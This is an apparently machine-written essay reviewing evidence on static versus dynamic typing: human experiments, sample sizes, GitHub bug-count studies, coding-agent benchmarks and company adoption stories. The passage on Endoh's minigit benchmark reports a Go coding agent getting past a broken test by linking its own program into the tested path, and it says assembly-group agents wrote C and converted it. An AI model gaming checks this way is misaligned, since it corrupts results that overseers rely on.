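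Mayer and colleagues expected static typing to help in four of the five tasks and to make no difference in the easiest. Instead, Java was faster in three, including the easiest, and Groovy was faster in two. Java's largest advantage was in a task that required building a nested data structure, which took a median of 23 minutes in Java and 44 in Groovy. The declared types showed how the parts of the structure fitted together. In a simpler task, the medians were 18 minutes in Java and 12 in Groovy. Based on records of which files people opened, the researchers suggested that programmers with types read the relevant classes carefully, while those without types guessed, ran the program and tried again, which worked well until the structure became complicated.

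This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it only after seeing the results. For each task, only one of the two starting groups, of 14 and 13 people, showed a significant difference, and it always favoured the language that the group had used second. The medians for the two groups combined favour the same languages, so learning is probably not the whole explanation. With so few people, though, a study of another 27 students could easily have found a different split across the five tasks.

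Both experiments removed help that programmers ordinarily have, including documentation and the editor suggestions that several people in the Hacker News thread valued. Participants used a plain text editor, which Hanenberg and colleagues chose because the usual editor supported Java much better than Groovy. The researchers also renamed variables whose names hinted at their types. Renaming them isolates the effect of the type system, but it makes the untyped code harder to read than code a careful programmer would write.

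### Types as documentation

Documentation might make up for missing types. *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) reports a randomised trial of this idea with four groups: types and documentation, types only, documentation only, and neither. Participants used Dart, a language with optional types that resembles Java. After a warm-up, each person did one long task, writing code to have a kitchen delivered to a customer from the nearest shop. The documentation was a short text with examples, because earlier research suggested that developers like this format.

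Documentation helped people with static typing more than people with dynamic typing. If documentation could replace types, it should have helped the people without types most. Endrikat and colleagues planned for 20 to 30 participants, or five to eight per group, and chose a task where they expected both types and documentation to help. Most of the participants came from a university that teaches Java from the first semester, so Luu suspected that some of the benefit of static typing came from familiarity with typed code.

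An earlier experiment in the same series, whose abstract Luu quotes, tested whether type names help programmers when nothing checks them. The names made the 20 participants faster, but a single wrong name slowed them down significantly. Prechelt and Tichy had studied the effect of checking. Both versions of their C programs came with documentation and declared types, and only the checking differed. Together, the two experiments suggest that programmers benefit from reading types, and that the checker is useful partly because it keeps those types correct.

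*Type Systems And Programmers* (2015), a thesis from Aalborg, describes another experiment with typed and untyped Dart, which was inconclusive. The programmers interviewed for the thesis still had definite opinions. They said that static typing improves security and acts as a contract between developers, and that dynamic typing makes development faster.

### How many programmers it would take

The main reason for these mixed results is that programmers differ so much in speed. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

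n = 2 × (a + b)² × (s ÷ d)²

Here, d is the difference the researchers want to be able to detect, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's times vary. The value of a is 1.96 if the researchers accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of studies where no difference exists. The value of b is 0.84 if they want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference.

The Shape of Code's *evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014) reanalysed Prechelt and Tichy's data and estimated that working without type checking added about 10 per cent to the time taken. The variation between people was about five times as large. So let the difference, d, be 10 per cent of the average time and the variation between people, s, be 50 per cent.

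n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (50 ÷ 10)² = 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392

The study would need about 390 people in each group, or nearly 800 in total. If each person worked for 27 hours, as Hanenberg's students did, the experiment would take about 21,000 hours, more than ten years of full-time work for one person. Even this estimate may be too low, because in four of the five tasks that Mayer and colleagues set, the standard deviation ranged from about half the average to almost as large as the average. If it were three quarters of the average, each group would need about 880 people.

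With 25 people in each group, close to the size of Hanenberg's experiment, and the same spread of 50 per cent, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 40 per cent. If the real difference is 10 per cent, they will detect it about one time in nine. When they do, they will overestimate it, because only a measured difference of about 28 per cent or more counts as significant in a study of that size. Researchers who run small experiments on a modest effect will therefore mostly find no significant difference, and occasionally find a large one, sometimes in the wrong direction.

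Having each participant work both with and without static types should reduce the number of participants needed, because each programmer is compared with themselves. Hanenberg and colleagues chose this design for that reason, but it does not always help much. In the same four tasks from Mayer and colleagues' study, the difference between a person's Java and Groovy times varied about as much as the difference between two unrelated people's times would have, partly because people were faster on their second attempt, which favoured Java in one group and Groovy in the other.

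Longer tasks would be more realistic, but they cost more to run and allow more variation between participants. Hanenberg and colleagues avoided loops and recursion, which make a program repeat steps, because they expected these to increase the variation. The tasks that are easiest to measure are therefore unlike the work that teams choose a language for.

### Luu's verdict

Luu reviewed these experiments, except the Aalborg thesis, along with other studies, and concluded that most had found very small effects, if any. He acknowledged a bias towards typed languages, which he likes, though he hadn't noticed that they made him more productive or less prone to bugs. He thought only three controlled experiments had found an effect large enough to matter in practice. Of these, Prechelt's comparison of 80 programs favoured dynamic typing, and Endrikat and colleagues' experiment favoured static typing.

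The third was a contest in which hardware designers had 90 minutes to design a small circuit. Five of the nine who used Verilog, an untyped language, produced a design that passed all the tests. None of the five who used VHDL, which is typed, finished in time. But the contestants had chosen their own languages, and real hardware projects last much longer than 90 minutes. Luu pointed out that VHDL might require more work at the start, which would matter less in a longer project.

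He also found no comprehensive studies of experienced programmers, gradual typing, or maintaining a large program that the programmer already knew. At the places he had worked, a three-month project counted as small, yet it would be many times larger than anything in a controlled experiment.

Apart from quoting whichever study suited them, people most often responded to this research by telling Luu that controlled experiments cannot measure the effect of types. He replied that he had never heard a specific reason for this that would not apply equally to every other field that studies human behaviour. Many of those fields face harder problems, and he thought programming researchers should respond to narrow experiments by running more of them. Other people said that nobody had studied their particular language. Luu thought a position was weak if the best one could say for it was that no evidence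 contradicted it.

Luu is right that the effect can be measured in principle, and the sample-size calculation shows why nobody has measured it well. His conclusion that any effect is small goes slightly beyond the evidence. An experiment with 25 people per group that finds no difference is still compatible with a true difference of 28 per cent in either direction. The experiments make it unlikely that typing doubles or halves everybody's speed, but they don't rule out a smaller difference that would matter to an employer. Some effects on particular tasks, such as the time saved in fixing type errors, were also large. Andreas Stefik, a co-author of several of these experiments, objected to the review more strongly, calling it a serious misrepresentation and saying that static and dynamic typing were well studied.

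Both sides of the Hacker News argument about this research were partly right. flatline could cite experiments in which static types helped people fix type errors and navigate unfamiliar code. Dan42 was right that nobody had shown a general productivity gain for either kind of typing. The first premise of the comparison argument, that controlled studies have not settled which is better, therefore holds for these experiments. None of them used TypeScript, so developers who chose it over JavaScript had even less experimental evidence for their choice.

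### Coding agents as subjects

In 2026, Luu returned to the question with coding agents instead of people. He had seen claims that dynamic languages suit AI better because their programs are shorter. Users pay for AI models by the token, a small piece of text, and in one widely cited comparison, programs in C took 2.6 times as many tokens as programs in Clojure, a dynamic language. But those programs were tiny, averaging 70 tokens in J, an extremely compact language.

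Luu set two larger tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, which he described as the best publicly available GPT model. In one, agents had to write a decoder for Zstd, a file compression format, from its published specification, without internet access or sight of the tests. In the other, they had to reproduce Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. They could see some of the Pandoc tests, and Luu scored them on others he had held back. He ran each task in many languages and at two settings, medium and ultra, with the agent doing much more work at ultra.

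Before looking at the results, he recorded his guesses. He was 95 per cent confident that the claimed advantage of dynamic languages would not hold, and 98 per cent confident that J would lose its lead. Both guesses seem to have been correct. He also gave a 60 per cent chance that static languages would do somewhat better at the ultra setting, reasoning that a type checker gives the agent faster feedback. The results were inconclusive on this guess, but he leaned towards calling it wrong.

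Neither static nor dynamic typing was clearly better. On the Zstd task at medium, the common dynamic languages tended to be cheaper and more accurate than the static ones. At ultra the results were mixed, and a couple of static languages did best. On Pandoc, typing showed no strong relationship with either cost or success. The much larger Pandoc task also did not support a draft reader's prediction that static languages would overtake dynamic ones as programs grew. Popular languages did somewhat better than obscure ones on both tasks.

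Specific quirks explained many of the scores. At medium, 36 of the 40 Zstd decoders written in Clojure failed tests because they used a conversion that raises an error for byte values from 128 to 255. Clojure did much better on Pandoc. Someone who saw only the Zstd scores might have blamed dynamic typing for the failures.

Luu also examined an earlier benchmark by Endoh, in which the agent Claude Code wrote a small program called minigit in different languages. Endoh reported that the only failures in 600 runs were in Rust and Haskell, both statically typed, and suggested that difficult languages might slow the AI down. Luu found that one test looked for the agent's program in the wrong place, where no file existed, and that the Rust programs failed the test only for this reason. The first agent working in Go then got around the problem by placing a link there to its own program, so from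 then on the test ran that Go program regardless of the language being tested. When Luu scored the Rust programs correctly, they all passed. Another check passed whether or not the value it examined was right.

Luu's own experiments had similar problems. He estimated that agents had fixed more than 100 faults in the set-up at his direction, counting each affected language separately, and he expected that more remained. At first, agents in the assembly-language group had written their programs in C and converted them. The tests also missed some differences between languages. In a quick search, an agent found memory errors in all of the Pandoc programs written in C and all but one of those in C++. Luu thought that fixing these errors would make those programs cost well over what the ones in Rust did, a language designed to prevent such errors. Hidden faults of this kind matter more than scores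 on visible tests for assessing GitHub's claim that types act as a safety net for AI-written code.

Unlike the programmers in the human experiments, an agent can start each run with no memory of the previous one, so learning does not get mixed up with the effect of the language. Experiments with agents are also cheap enough to repeat. Luu put the cost of one Zstd decoder at about $20 and thought that nobody would ever have paid enough professional programmers to run the same study.

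But 40 runs of one model are more like 40 attempts by one programmer than a sample of 40 programmers. They show how well that model handles each language, and another model might do best in different languages. Agents may also gain less from types than people do. If Mayer and colleagues are right, types helped their students decide which classes to read and how to combine them, but an agent can read a program of that size almost at once. Luu suspected that agents do worse in obscure languages partly because AI companies train them less on those languages. People's skill also depends on training, but an experimenter can teach 49 students a new language in 16 hours, as Hanenberg did.

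Luu's experiments are more useful as a check on how researchers study people. Even with many runs per language, the apparent advantage of dynamic typing on one task disappeared when he changed a setting. He thought it was even harder to generalise from one task to another in human studies. By that standard, even a study of 800 programmers would not be enough to generalise from if they all did the same task.

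## Bug counts and code repositories

Experiments small enough to fund tend to miss modest effects. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, provides evidence that costs less to collect. It keeps the history of millions of real projects as commits, which are saved changes to the code, each with the programmer's short description of the change. Researchers can count the commits that fix bugs and compare the counts across languages.

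### Ray and colleagues' 729 projects

In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014) counted bug fixes in projects across 17 languages. They took the 50 most popular projects in each language and dropped those with little history, which left 729 projects and about 1.5 million commits. They treated a commit as a bug fix if its message contained a word such as "error", "bug" or "fix".

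A raw count would mostly show which projects were biggest. Ray and colleagues therefore used a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result:

log(expected bug fixes) = b₀ + b₁ log(commits) + b₂ log(age) + b₃ log(size) + b₄ log(developers) + L

Each language has its own value of L, which shows how far it is above or below the average after adjusting for the other four factors. Because the formula uses logarithms, L changes the expected number of bug fixes by a factor of e^L. For C++, L was 0.23, so a project that would have four bug fixes in an average language would have about five in C++ (4 × e^0.23). For Haskell, which is statically typed, L was −0.23, so the same project would have about 3.2.

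Eleven languages differed significantly from the average. C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more bug fixes, and Clojure, Haskell, Ruby, Scala and TypeScript had fewer. TypeScript had the lowest score, −0.43, which means 2.6 bug fixes for every four in the average language.

Ray and colleagues called the effect of language modest. The number of commits explained about 96 per cent of the variation between projects, and language explained less than 1 per cent. That comparison is a little misleading, because a project with more commits will almost inevitably have more bug-fixing commits. Language explained about 16 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for commits.

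To study typing, the researchers grouped the languages by their features. They found an advantage for static typing among functional languages, which build programs mainly out of functions. L was −0.25 for the static ones, Haskell and Scala, and −0.17 for the dynamic ones, Clojure and Erlang. The static pair therefore had about 8 per cent fewer bug fixes than the dynamic pair. C, C++ and Objective-C formed the worst group, with an L of 0.14. They are also statically typed, but programmers can override the type check and have to manage memory by hand.

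Ray and colleagues warned that even these modest effects might come from a confounder that the formula leaves out, such as people with certain personalities preferring functional, statically typed languages.

### Bitcoin as a TypeScript project

In Ray and colleagues' list of the most popular TypeScript projects, the top three are Bitcoin, Litecoin and qBittorrent, all C++ programs. The mistake came from GitHub's software, which identified languages by file extension. TypeScript files end in .ts, but so do files containing translations of a program's text. Luu had already called the study's data bogus in his review.

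In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (2019), Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues obtained the data and tried to reproduce the results. Only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any TypeScript. The earliest "TypeScript" commit dated from 2003, nine years before Microsoft released the language. The three largest genuine projects contained only type declarations, with no code to run. Berger and colleagues removed TypeScript, including its record score, from the analysis.

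They found a similar problem with V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's browser. V8 is written mostly in C++, but the data included 2,907 of its JavaScript commits and almost none of its C++ commits. The JavaScript commits were mainly tests that programmers had added after finding errors in the C++ code, so the study attributed C++ bugs to JavaScript.

The bug-fix labels were also unreliable. Berger and colleagues asked ten professional developers to check a sample of 400 commits, with three of them judging each one. The developers decided that 36 per cent of the supposed bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that 11 per cent of the other commits were. The keyword search had matched parts of words, so a commit about "infix operators" counted as a fix. Programmers on one project wrote that they had "closed" problems rather than "fixed" them, and the search missed 40 per cent of their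 bug fixes. If wording habits differ between languages, they could be mistaken for differences in quality.

Finally, Ray and colleagues had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. With 16 independent tests and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm in each, the risk of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56 per cent. Berger and colleagues set a stricter threshold and allowed for the wrong labels, and only four of the 11 findings remained statistically significant. C++ still had more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby had fewer. These four results show no pattern by typing, because C++ and Haskell are statically typed while Clojure and Ruby are dynamically typed. The predicted ranges for individual projects overlapped substantially even for C++ and Clojure, which were at opposite extremes.

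### The original authors reply

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reproduction had largely confirmed their results. They had noticed the TypeScript mistake themselves soon after publication and corrected the data for the 2017 journal version. The number of TypeScript projects fell from 96 to 14, and L changed from −0.43 to 0.15, which was no longer significant. They also thought the new threshold was far too strict. With a milder correction for chance, seven of the nine significant findings in the journal version remained significant. They rechecked 12 of the commits that the developers had rejected as bug fixes and judged that ten were real bug fixes.

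Berger, Maj and colleagues replied in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019), where they published all 71 of the rejected commits and disagreed with their developers about only six. They pointed out that the journal version never mentioned the TypeScript correction, and said that the milder correction would have changed their result only for Ruby. The two teams used different cut-offs, 5 per cent and 1 per cent, which explains much of their disagreement about how many findings survived.

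This disagreement matters little for the question of typing. In Ray and colleagues' seven findings, C, C++ and Objective-C do worse than average, and Clojure, Haskell, Ruby and Scala do better. Here too, both groups include statically typed languages. Both teams also accept that the true effect may be zero, but they disagree about whether the original paper made that clear. Its journal version included the phrase "static typing is better than dynamic", and Berger and colleagues found that 26 of the 30 later papers that discussed the results treated them as cause and effect.

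Cleaner data might not have helped much. In two projects that Berger and colleagues examined, only about 5 per cent of the bugs had anything to do with the language. If that is typical, a language that prevented every such bug would have an L of about −0.05. The standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in each estimate, was about 0.05 for most languages, so the study could easily have failed to detect even an effect of that size. Berger and colleagues doubt that anyone can answer the question by collecting data from GitHub.

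### Bugs that a checker would have caught

Other researchers have taken known bugs and asked whether a type checker would have reported them, which avoids comparing projects. Gao, Bird and Barr did this in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017) for 400 bugs in 398 JavaScript projects. They chose the bugs at random from those that programmers had reported and fixed on GitHub. For each one, they retrieved the code as it stood just before the fix, read the bug report and the fix, and added type declarations to the code that the fix had changed. They then ran two checkers, TypeScript and Facebook's Flow. They spent at most ten minutes per bug on each checker.

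In one of their examples, which resembles the delivery-fee bug, a program passes text to a function that should add numbers. The fix replaces the text with a number, which shows that the programmer meant the function to take numbers. Once the function's parameters are declared as numbers, both checkers report the original call as an error.

A researcher could abuse this method and make a checker report an error for any bug by declaring a number to be text. Gao and colleagues therefore accepted only declarations that would also be true of the correct program. The three of them independently judged the same 80 bugs and all agreed on 86 per cent of them.

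After spending longer on 18 difficult bugs, they found that each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15 per cent. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 11.5 and 18.5 per cent. Most of the remaining bugs were mistakes about what the program was supposed to do.

The figure covers only bugs that programmers had already committed, because a project's history contains no others. If a programmer writes `total("20")`, sees the wrong answer and corrects it a minute later, the mistake never enters the history. To count such mistakes, researchers would have to record what people do in their editors. The bugs in the sample had usually also survived testing and review, so Gao and colleagues think that 15 per cent greatly understates what a checker catches.

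However, Gao and colleagues also assumed that the whole team would declare its types thoroughly and fix every error the checker reported. Knowing where each bug was and what the correct code looked like, they spent an average of about five minutes on each detectable bug with TypeScript and four with Flow. A team that doesn't know where its bugs are has to declare types everywhere. They showed the result to an engineering manager at Microsoft, who called a change that prevented a tenth of such bugs a "no-brainer", unless it doubled development time or something similar. The study did not measure development time.

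### Percentages of what?

Two other estimates come from Python. Evan Farrer tested the claim that a program with good unit tests, which are small automatic tests of its parts, doesn't need static types. He translated four Python programs that had such tests line by line into Haskell, whose type checker is much stricter than TypeScript's. He found 17 type errors in 7,576 lines of Python, with nine in one program, six in another, two in the third and none in the fourth.

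Farrer counted only errors that he could reproduce in the original program, and some were in code that the tests ran. For example, one function might return a discount for large orders and nothing for small ones, while another multiplies the result by 100. Tests can run every line of both functions without multiplying nothing by 100. So Farrer showed that these tests had not made type checking redundant. Critics replied that some of the tests were very thin, and Farrer had not assessed their quality. Some of the errors occurred only if another programmer misused the code, so users may never have encountered them.

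Robert Smallshire, a software consultant in Norway, reached a much more favourable conclusion about dynamic typing in his talk *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Dynamic Typing for Practical Programs*. Using GitHub data, he estimated that about 2.7 per cent of Python bugs were type errors, which others often round down to 2 per cent.

Gao and colleagues' 15 per cent, Smallshire's 2.7 per cent and Farrer's 17 errors are measured against different totals, so they don't necessarily conflict. Farrer divided by lines of code, and nobody knows how many other bugs his four programs contained. If they had 15 bugs per thousand lines, there were about 114 in all, and his 17 would be 15 per cent of them. At 50 per thousand, the total would be about 379 and the share 4.5 per cent.

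The share of bugs that are type errors also depends on whether they are counted before or after testing. In the earlier invented example, a team made 40 type errors in a month, and its tests would have caught 36. Suppose the team also made 60 other mistakes, and the tests caught 36 of those. Type errors would be 40 per cent of the team's mistakes, but only four of the 28 that got past the tests, or 14 per cent. Someone who favours static typing could quote the first figure, and someone who opposes it could quote the second.

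The results also depend on what counts as a type error. Gao and colleagues tested their bugs with two versions of TypeScript. The newer version could also report code that used a possibly missing value, and it detected 22 more bugs. With the older version, the headline figure would have been 9.5 per cent. The language may matter too. JavaScript lets some mismatches pass that would stop a Python program, so more of them may remain in the code until somebody reports them.

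### TypeScript projects against JavaScript projects

If a type checker could catch 15 per cent of bugs, projects that use one should have fewer bugs. In *To Type or Not to Type?*, Bogner and Merkel (2022) looked for this effect in 604 GitHub applications, 305 in TypeScript and 299 in JavaScript. On automatic measures, the TypeScript code had about 13 warning signs of poor design per thousand lines, compared with 26 for JavaScript, and scored as easier to understand.

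However, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in the TypeScript projects, on average 21 per cent against 13 per cent in the JavaScript ones. Bugs also stayed open slightly longer in TypeScript, 33 days against 32. Bogner and Merkel contrast this with an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues of 600 projects in ten languages, in which bugs took 59.5 per cent longer to resolve in dynamically typed languages.

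The TypeScript projects had 44 per cent more commits and nearly three times as many reported problems, so they may have had more users looking for faults, or teams that kept better records, rather than bugs created by type checking. Bogner and Merkel identified bug fixes from commit messages, as Ray and colleagues had, so a team that labels its fixes carefully appears to have more bugs than one that writes "changes". They also didn't use a regression to adjust for project age or number of developers when comparing the two groups.

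Their result could be compatible with Gao and colleagues' figure. If TypeScript prevented 15 per cent of bugs, bug fixes would have made up about 23 per cent of commits in the TypeScript projects without it, almost twice the JavaScript share. The two groups of projects would then have to differ greatly in something besides types. That is quite possible, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of types.

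The amount of checking can also vary greatly between TypeScript projects. A programmer can declare a piece of data as `any`, which switches off most checking for it. The TypeScript projects used `any` about once per hundred lines on average. Those that used it more had slightly more warning signs in their code, but no clear difference in their share of bug fixes. Python has a similar option. Nsofor and Greenman (2025), in *Toward a Corpus Study of the Dynamic Gradual Type*, are studying how programmers use it in 221 projects that run the type checker mypy, and have identified eight patterns so far. Gao and colleagues assumed thorough declarations, which are therefore a best case, and researchers know less about what ordinary teams get from a checker. *An Empirical Study of Type-Related Defects in Python Projects*, which takes its approach from Gao and colleagues, gives this gap as the reason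 for examining 210 Python projects.

### Type errors in code written by models

In its article on typed languages, GitHub cites a much larger percentage from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025), which found that 94 per cent of compile errors in model-written code were type errors. A compile error is a fault that prevents the compiler from building the program.

The 94 per cent is a share of compiler errors, a different denominator from the earlier figures. Compilers mainly report syntax errors and failed type checks, and language models rarely make syntax errors, so nearly all the compiler errors in their code are type errors. Code that charges the wrong delivery fee still compiles, so it isn't counted. The figure therefore doesn't show that a type checker would catch most of a model's mistakes, or that models make more type errors than people do.

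*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* cites compile errors in 44 per cent of one collection of programs that GPT-4 translated between languages, and a rate of about 25 per cent when OpenAI's o1 models translated C into Rust. GPT-4 and o1 are now old models. In the paper's own tests, larger models in Google's Gemma family made fewer compile errors than smaller ones.

The paper's main proposal is to use the type system while the model writes code. At each step, software rules out any continuation that could not become a well-typed program. Some compile errors still remained because the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself and ran out of time or space before finishing the program.

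Coding agents usually run the compiler themselves and correct the errors it reports. Most of their type errors therefore take time and money to fix but never reach a reviewer or user, like the mistakes a programmer fixes a minute after making them. Researchers could test GitHub's claim that types are a safety net for AI-written code by repeating Gao and colleagues' procedure on bugs that agents had committed to dynamically typed projects.

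### Whether the repositories settle the question

Studies of code repositories have not settled whether static typing is better. Comparisons between projects have produced results in both directions, and nobody has separated the effect of types from the effects of the people who choose them. None of these studies is a controlled experiment, but a clear answer from them would have made the first premise of the comparison argument irrelevant.

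These results make a very large effect less likely. If static typing halved the number of bugs, L would be about 0.7 lower for the static languages. After Berger and colleagues' corrections, L differed by about 0.3 between the two most extreme languages, and the one with fewer bug fixes was dynamically typed. Static typing could halve the number of bugs only if confounders masked more than half of the benefit.

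Gao and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence for static typing here, because each buggy program served as its own comparison. It shows that a type checker can detect a worthwhile share of the bugs that reach a project's shared code, but not whether catching them is worth the time a team spends declaring types.

Many people also had to choose before the study was published. Microsoft released TypeScript in 2012, and teams that adopted it in the next five years did not have Gao and colleagues' figure.

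## How programmers chose between static and dynamic typing

TypeScript's early users, like earlier programmers choosing a language, relied on their own experience and on what other programmers told them. Their choices are a kind of evidence, because many skilled people made them and had to deal with the consequences.

### Two traditions

Static and dynamic typing began within a few years of each other, and neither was designed to prevent bugs. IBM released Fortran in 1957 for scientific calculation. Its compiler had to use different machine instructions for whole numbers and fractions, so it treated variables whose names began with I to N as whole numbers. John McCarthy designed Lisp soon afterwards for research on artificial intelligence, where programs handled lists of symbols that could contain almost anything. Lisp attached the type to the data rather than to the variable, so the same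 variable could hold a number and later a list. Pascal, C and Java later used static typing and Smalltalk used dynamic typing, while Milner designed ML to combine Lisp's flexibility with static checks.

Python, Ruby and JavaScript appeared in the 1990s and became very popular in the 2000s, when companies were building websites. JavaScript had little competition because it was the only language every browser could run. Many people preferred Python and Ruby to Java because they could get a site working with much less code.

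Dynamic typing also allowed techniques that a static checker would have struggled with. In Ruby on Rails, a popular set of tools for building websites, a programmer can write `has_many :invoices` in the code for a customer, and while the program runs, Ruby creates the methods for fetching that customer's invoices. A checker reading the code beforehand cannot find these methods, because nobody wrote them out. Stripe's *Sorbet*, an account of how the payments company added types to Ruby, calls this technique one of the biggest reasons for the success of projects like Rails.

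Cassidy Williams of GitHub recommends types for code written with AI, but in GitHub's article on typed languages she also says she loves that on a typical side project she can "just write code and not define every aspect of something". Jukka Lehtosalo (2019), in *Our journey to type checking 4 million lines of Python*, argues for static typing by calling types "verified documentation". A comment that a function takes a list of names may remain long after somebody has changed the function, but the checker will usually report a type declaration that is out of date in this way.

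Williams and Lehtosalo could both be right, because she is talking about a small project she wrote herself and he is talking about tens of thousands of lines of code that several engineers share.

### Types for Python at Dropbox

Lehtosalo created mypy, the most widely used separate type checker for Python when he wrote. He began the work around 2010 as a doctoral student at Cambridge, building on earlier research into gradual typing. His first checker was for Alore, a small language of his own, but Alore had no real programs to test it on, so he adapted it to a variant of Python. At a conference in 2013, Python's creator, Guido van Rossum, persuaded him to drop his special notation so that programs with types would still be ordinary Python. Van Rossum also persuaded him to join Dropbox, a file-storage company with millions of lines of Python.

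Engineers at Dropbox were losing time working out how to use existing functions, such as whether a function could return nothing, or whether its argument had to be a list or could be any sequence. Lehtosalo says successful companies using Python may eventually consider rewriting all their code in a statically typed language. Gradual typing let Dropbox avoid such a rewrite.

Python added a standard notation for types in 2015. Lehtosalo, who helped write it, says he and his collaborators discussed it openly with other Python users partly "to avoid being branded heretics". Users' suspicion of types faded once they saw that types would remain optional and, in his view, once they understood that types were useful.

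By the end of 2016, Dropbox engineers had added types to about 420,000 lines of code, mostly because they wanted to. The typed code in the company's largest codebase reached almost four million lines in about three years. By then the company required types in new files and in most existing ones, and it sent teams weekly emails about their progress.

Dropbox also had to improve the checker itself. A full check of the code took more than 15 minutes, so a small team spent about four months writing a compiler that made mypy roughly four times as fast. The company built a tool that inferred types from test runs, but few people used it, and engineers added most of the types by hand. If they annotated 500 lines an hour, four million lines would take 8,000 hours. That is more than four years of work for one person, or one day each for a thousand engineers, so a large company could justify the work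 even if the benefit was modest.

Lehtosalo relies on surveys of mypy's users, the spread of types through the company and his own experience as an engineer. He reports no bug counts or delivery times from before and after the change. He says nobody he has talked to who made the change has regretted it, but he created mypy, and people who tried it and gave up were less likely to discuss it with him.

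### Types for Ruby at Stripe

By 2017, hundreds of engineers at Stripe had written millions of lines of code, most of it in Ruby. New engineers found the code hard to learn, and experienced ones were afraid to make large changes. Iry (2019) writes in *State of Sorbet Spring 2019* that rewriting everything in a statically typed language would have been a massive undertaking.

Stripe decided to add types after asking its engineers what slowed them down. *Why did Stripe build Sorbet?* describes a team that picked three priorities every six months, after a survey of developer productivity. One priority was static typing for the most valuable parts of the Ruby code. Ruby programmers at Stripe had also seen colleagues use Flow, a type checker for JavaScript, and kept asking for something similar.

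The company looked at two existing Ruby checkers. One was too slow, and the other had faults that could be fixed only by nearly rewriting it. In November 2017, engineers started writing their own checker, Sorbet, and six months later every change to the Ruby code had to pass it. By May 2022 the code had over 15 million lines in 150,000 files, according to Changelog's *Types will win in the end*. Sorbet ran on all of it, and 85 per cent of the non-test files used a strict setting that requires types for every method.

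*With types, seeing is believing* describes how to introduce a type checker gradually, as Stripe did. At first the checker does only basic checks, such as looking for misspelled names, and runs silently for days or weeks. When somebody's change causes a type error, the checker alerts the people who want to introduce types, rather than the person who made the change. They then work out whether it has found a real bug or the checker needs fixing. The team learns how often the checker is right about the team's code, which it couldn't learn from any published study. However, the people judging the errors already want the checker.

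Some of Stripe's claims about Sorbet, its type checker, are easy to believe without a trial. Misspelled names used to cause errors in the live system, and the company says Sorbet now catches them before they do. Engineers could see those errors stop, and they knew how the checker prevented them.

Stripe's evidence about productivity is weaker. Its article quotes Justin Duke, an engineer who thought Sorbet's editor extension might be the largest improvement to his productivity on the company's Ruby code since he joined. He wrote this on the day the extension came out, after trying it for a few minutes. In that time he could tell that it made method definitions easier to find, but not how much more work he would finish in a month.

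Still, several engineers seem to have valued this help navigating the code as much as the error reports. Hanenberg and colleagues' experiments did not measure this benefit because their participants used a plain text editor.

The headline figures can overstate how much of a program has types, because a file can count as checked even if the checker has little information about the data passing through it. Shopify, whose online shop software is also written in Ruby, reported that 80 per cent of the files in its main program had type checking switched on. But only half of the methods declared their types, and the checker could identify the types for just under half of the calls.

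### TypeScript on GitHub

TypeScript also began as a way to manage large programs. According to GitHub's *TypeScript’s rise in the AI era*, Anders Hejlsberg and his colleagues at Microsoft wanted to help teams that had millions of lines of JavaScript, because the language gave them no support in understanding that code. Hejlsberg remembers hoping that perhaps a quarter of JavaScript programmers would adopt TypeScript.

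In August 2025, TypeScript became the most-used language on GitHub by number of contributors. The Python and JavaScript growth figures below come from GitHub's *What the fastest-growing tools reveal about how software is being built*, and the TypeScript figures come from Linuxiac's *TypeScript Overtakes Python to Become GitHub’s #1 Programming Language in 2025*. The Python and JavaScript totals are calculated from their growth figures.

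| Language | Contributors added in a year | Growth | Total in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | More than 1 million | 66% | 2.63 million |
| Python | About 850,000 | 49% | 2.59 million |
| JavaScript | About 427,000 | 25% | 2.15 million |

By the same calculation, TypeScript was third a year earlier, with about 1.58 million contributors, behind Python with 1.74 million and JavaScript with 1.72 million. TypeScript rose quickly, but its lead over Python was only about 42,000 contributors, and both dynamic languages were still growing.

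TypeScript ranks lower in other counts. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm whose ranking also draws on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, placed JavaScript first, Python second, TypeScript sixth and Ruby ninth in early 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports a survey of more than 30,000 people in which JavaScript led with 62 per cent and Python had 58 per cent. Types are clearly gaining among people who specialise in JavaScript, though. InfoQ's *State of JavaScript 2025* (2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents to another survey wrote only TypeScript, up from 34 per cent a year earlier.

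GitHub gives two main reasons for the rise. One is that popular frameworks, the ready-made foundations for websites, now set up new projects in TypeScript by default. The other is AI. Idan Gazit, who leads a research group at GitHub, says in GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* that static types provide "guardrails" and a quick way to check generated code. He also says AI models write better code in languages they have seen more often. A popular language could then become more popular, because more users give the models more examples, and better results from the models attract more users.

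This second effect would help any popular language, with or without static types. Python accounted for nearly half of new AI projects on GitHub in 2025, and 582,000 AI projects used it as their main language, compared with 86,000 for TypeScript. Use of shell scripts, which have no static types, grew by 206 per cent in AI-generated projects. Gazit thinks this is because few people enjoy writing them and an agent can now write them instead.

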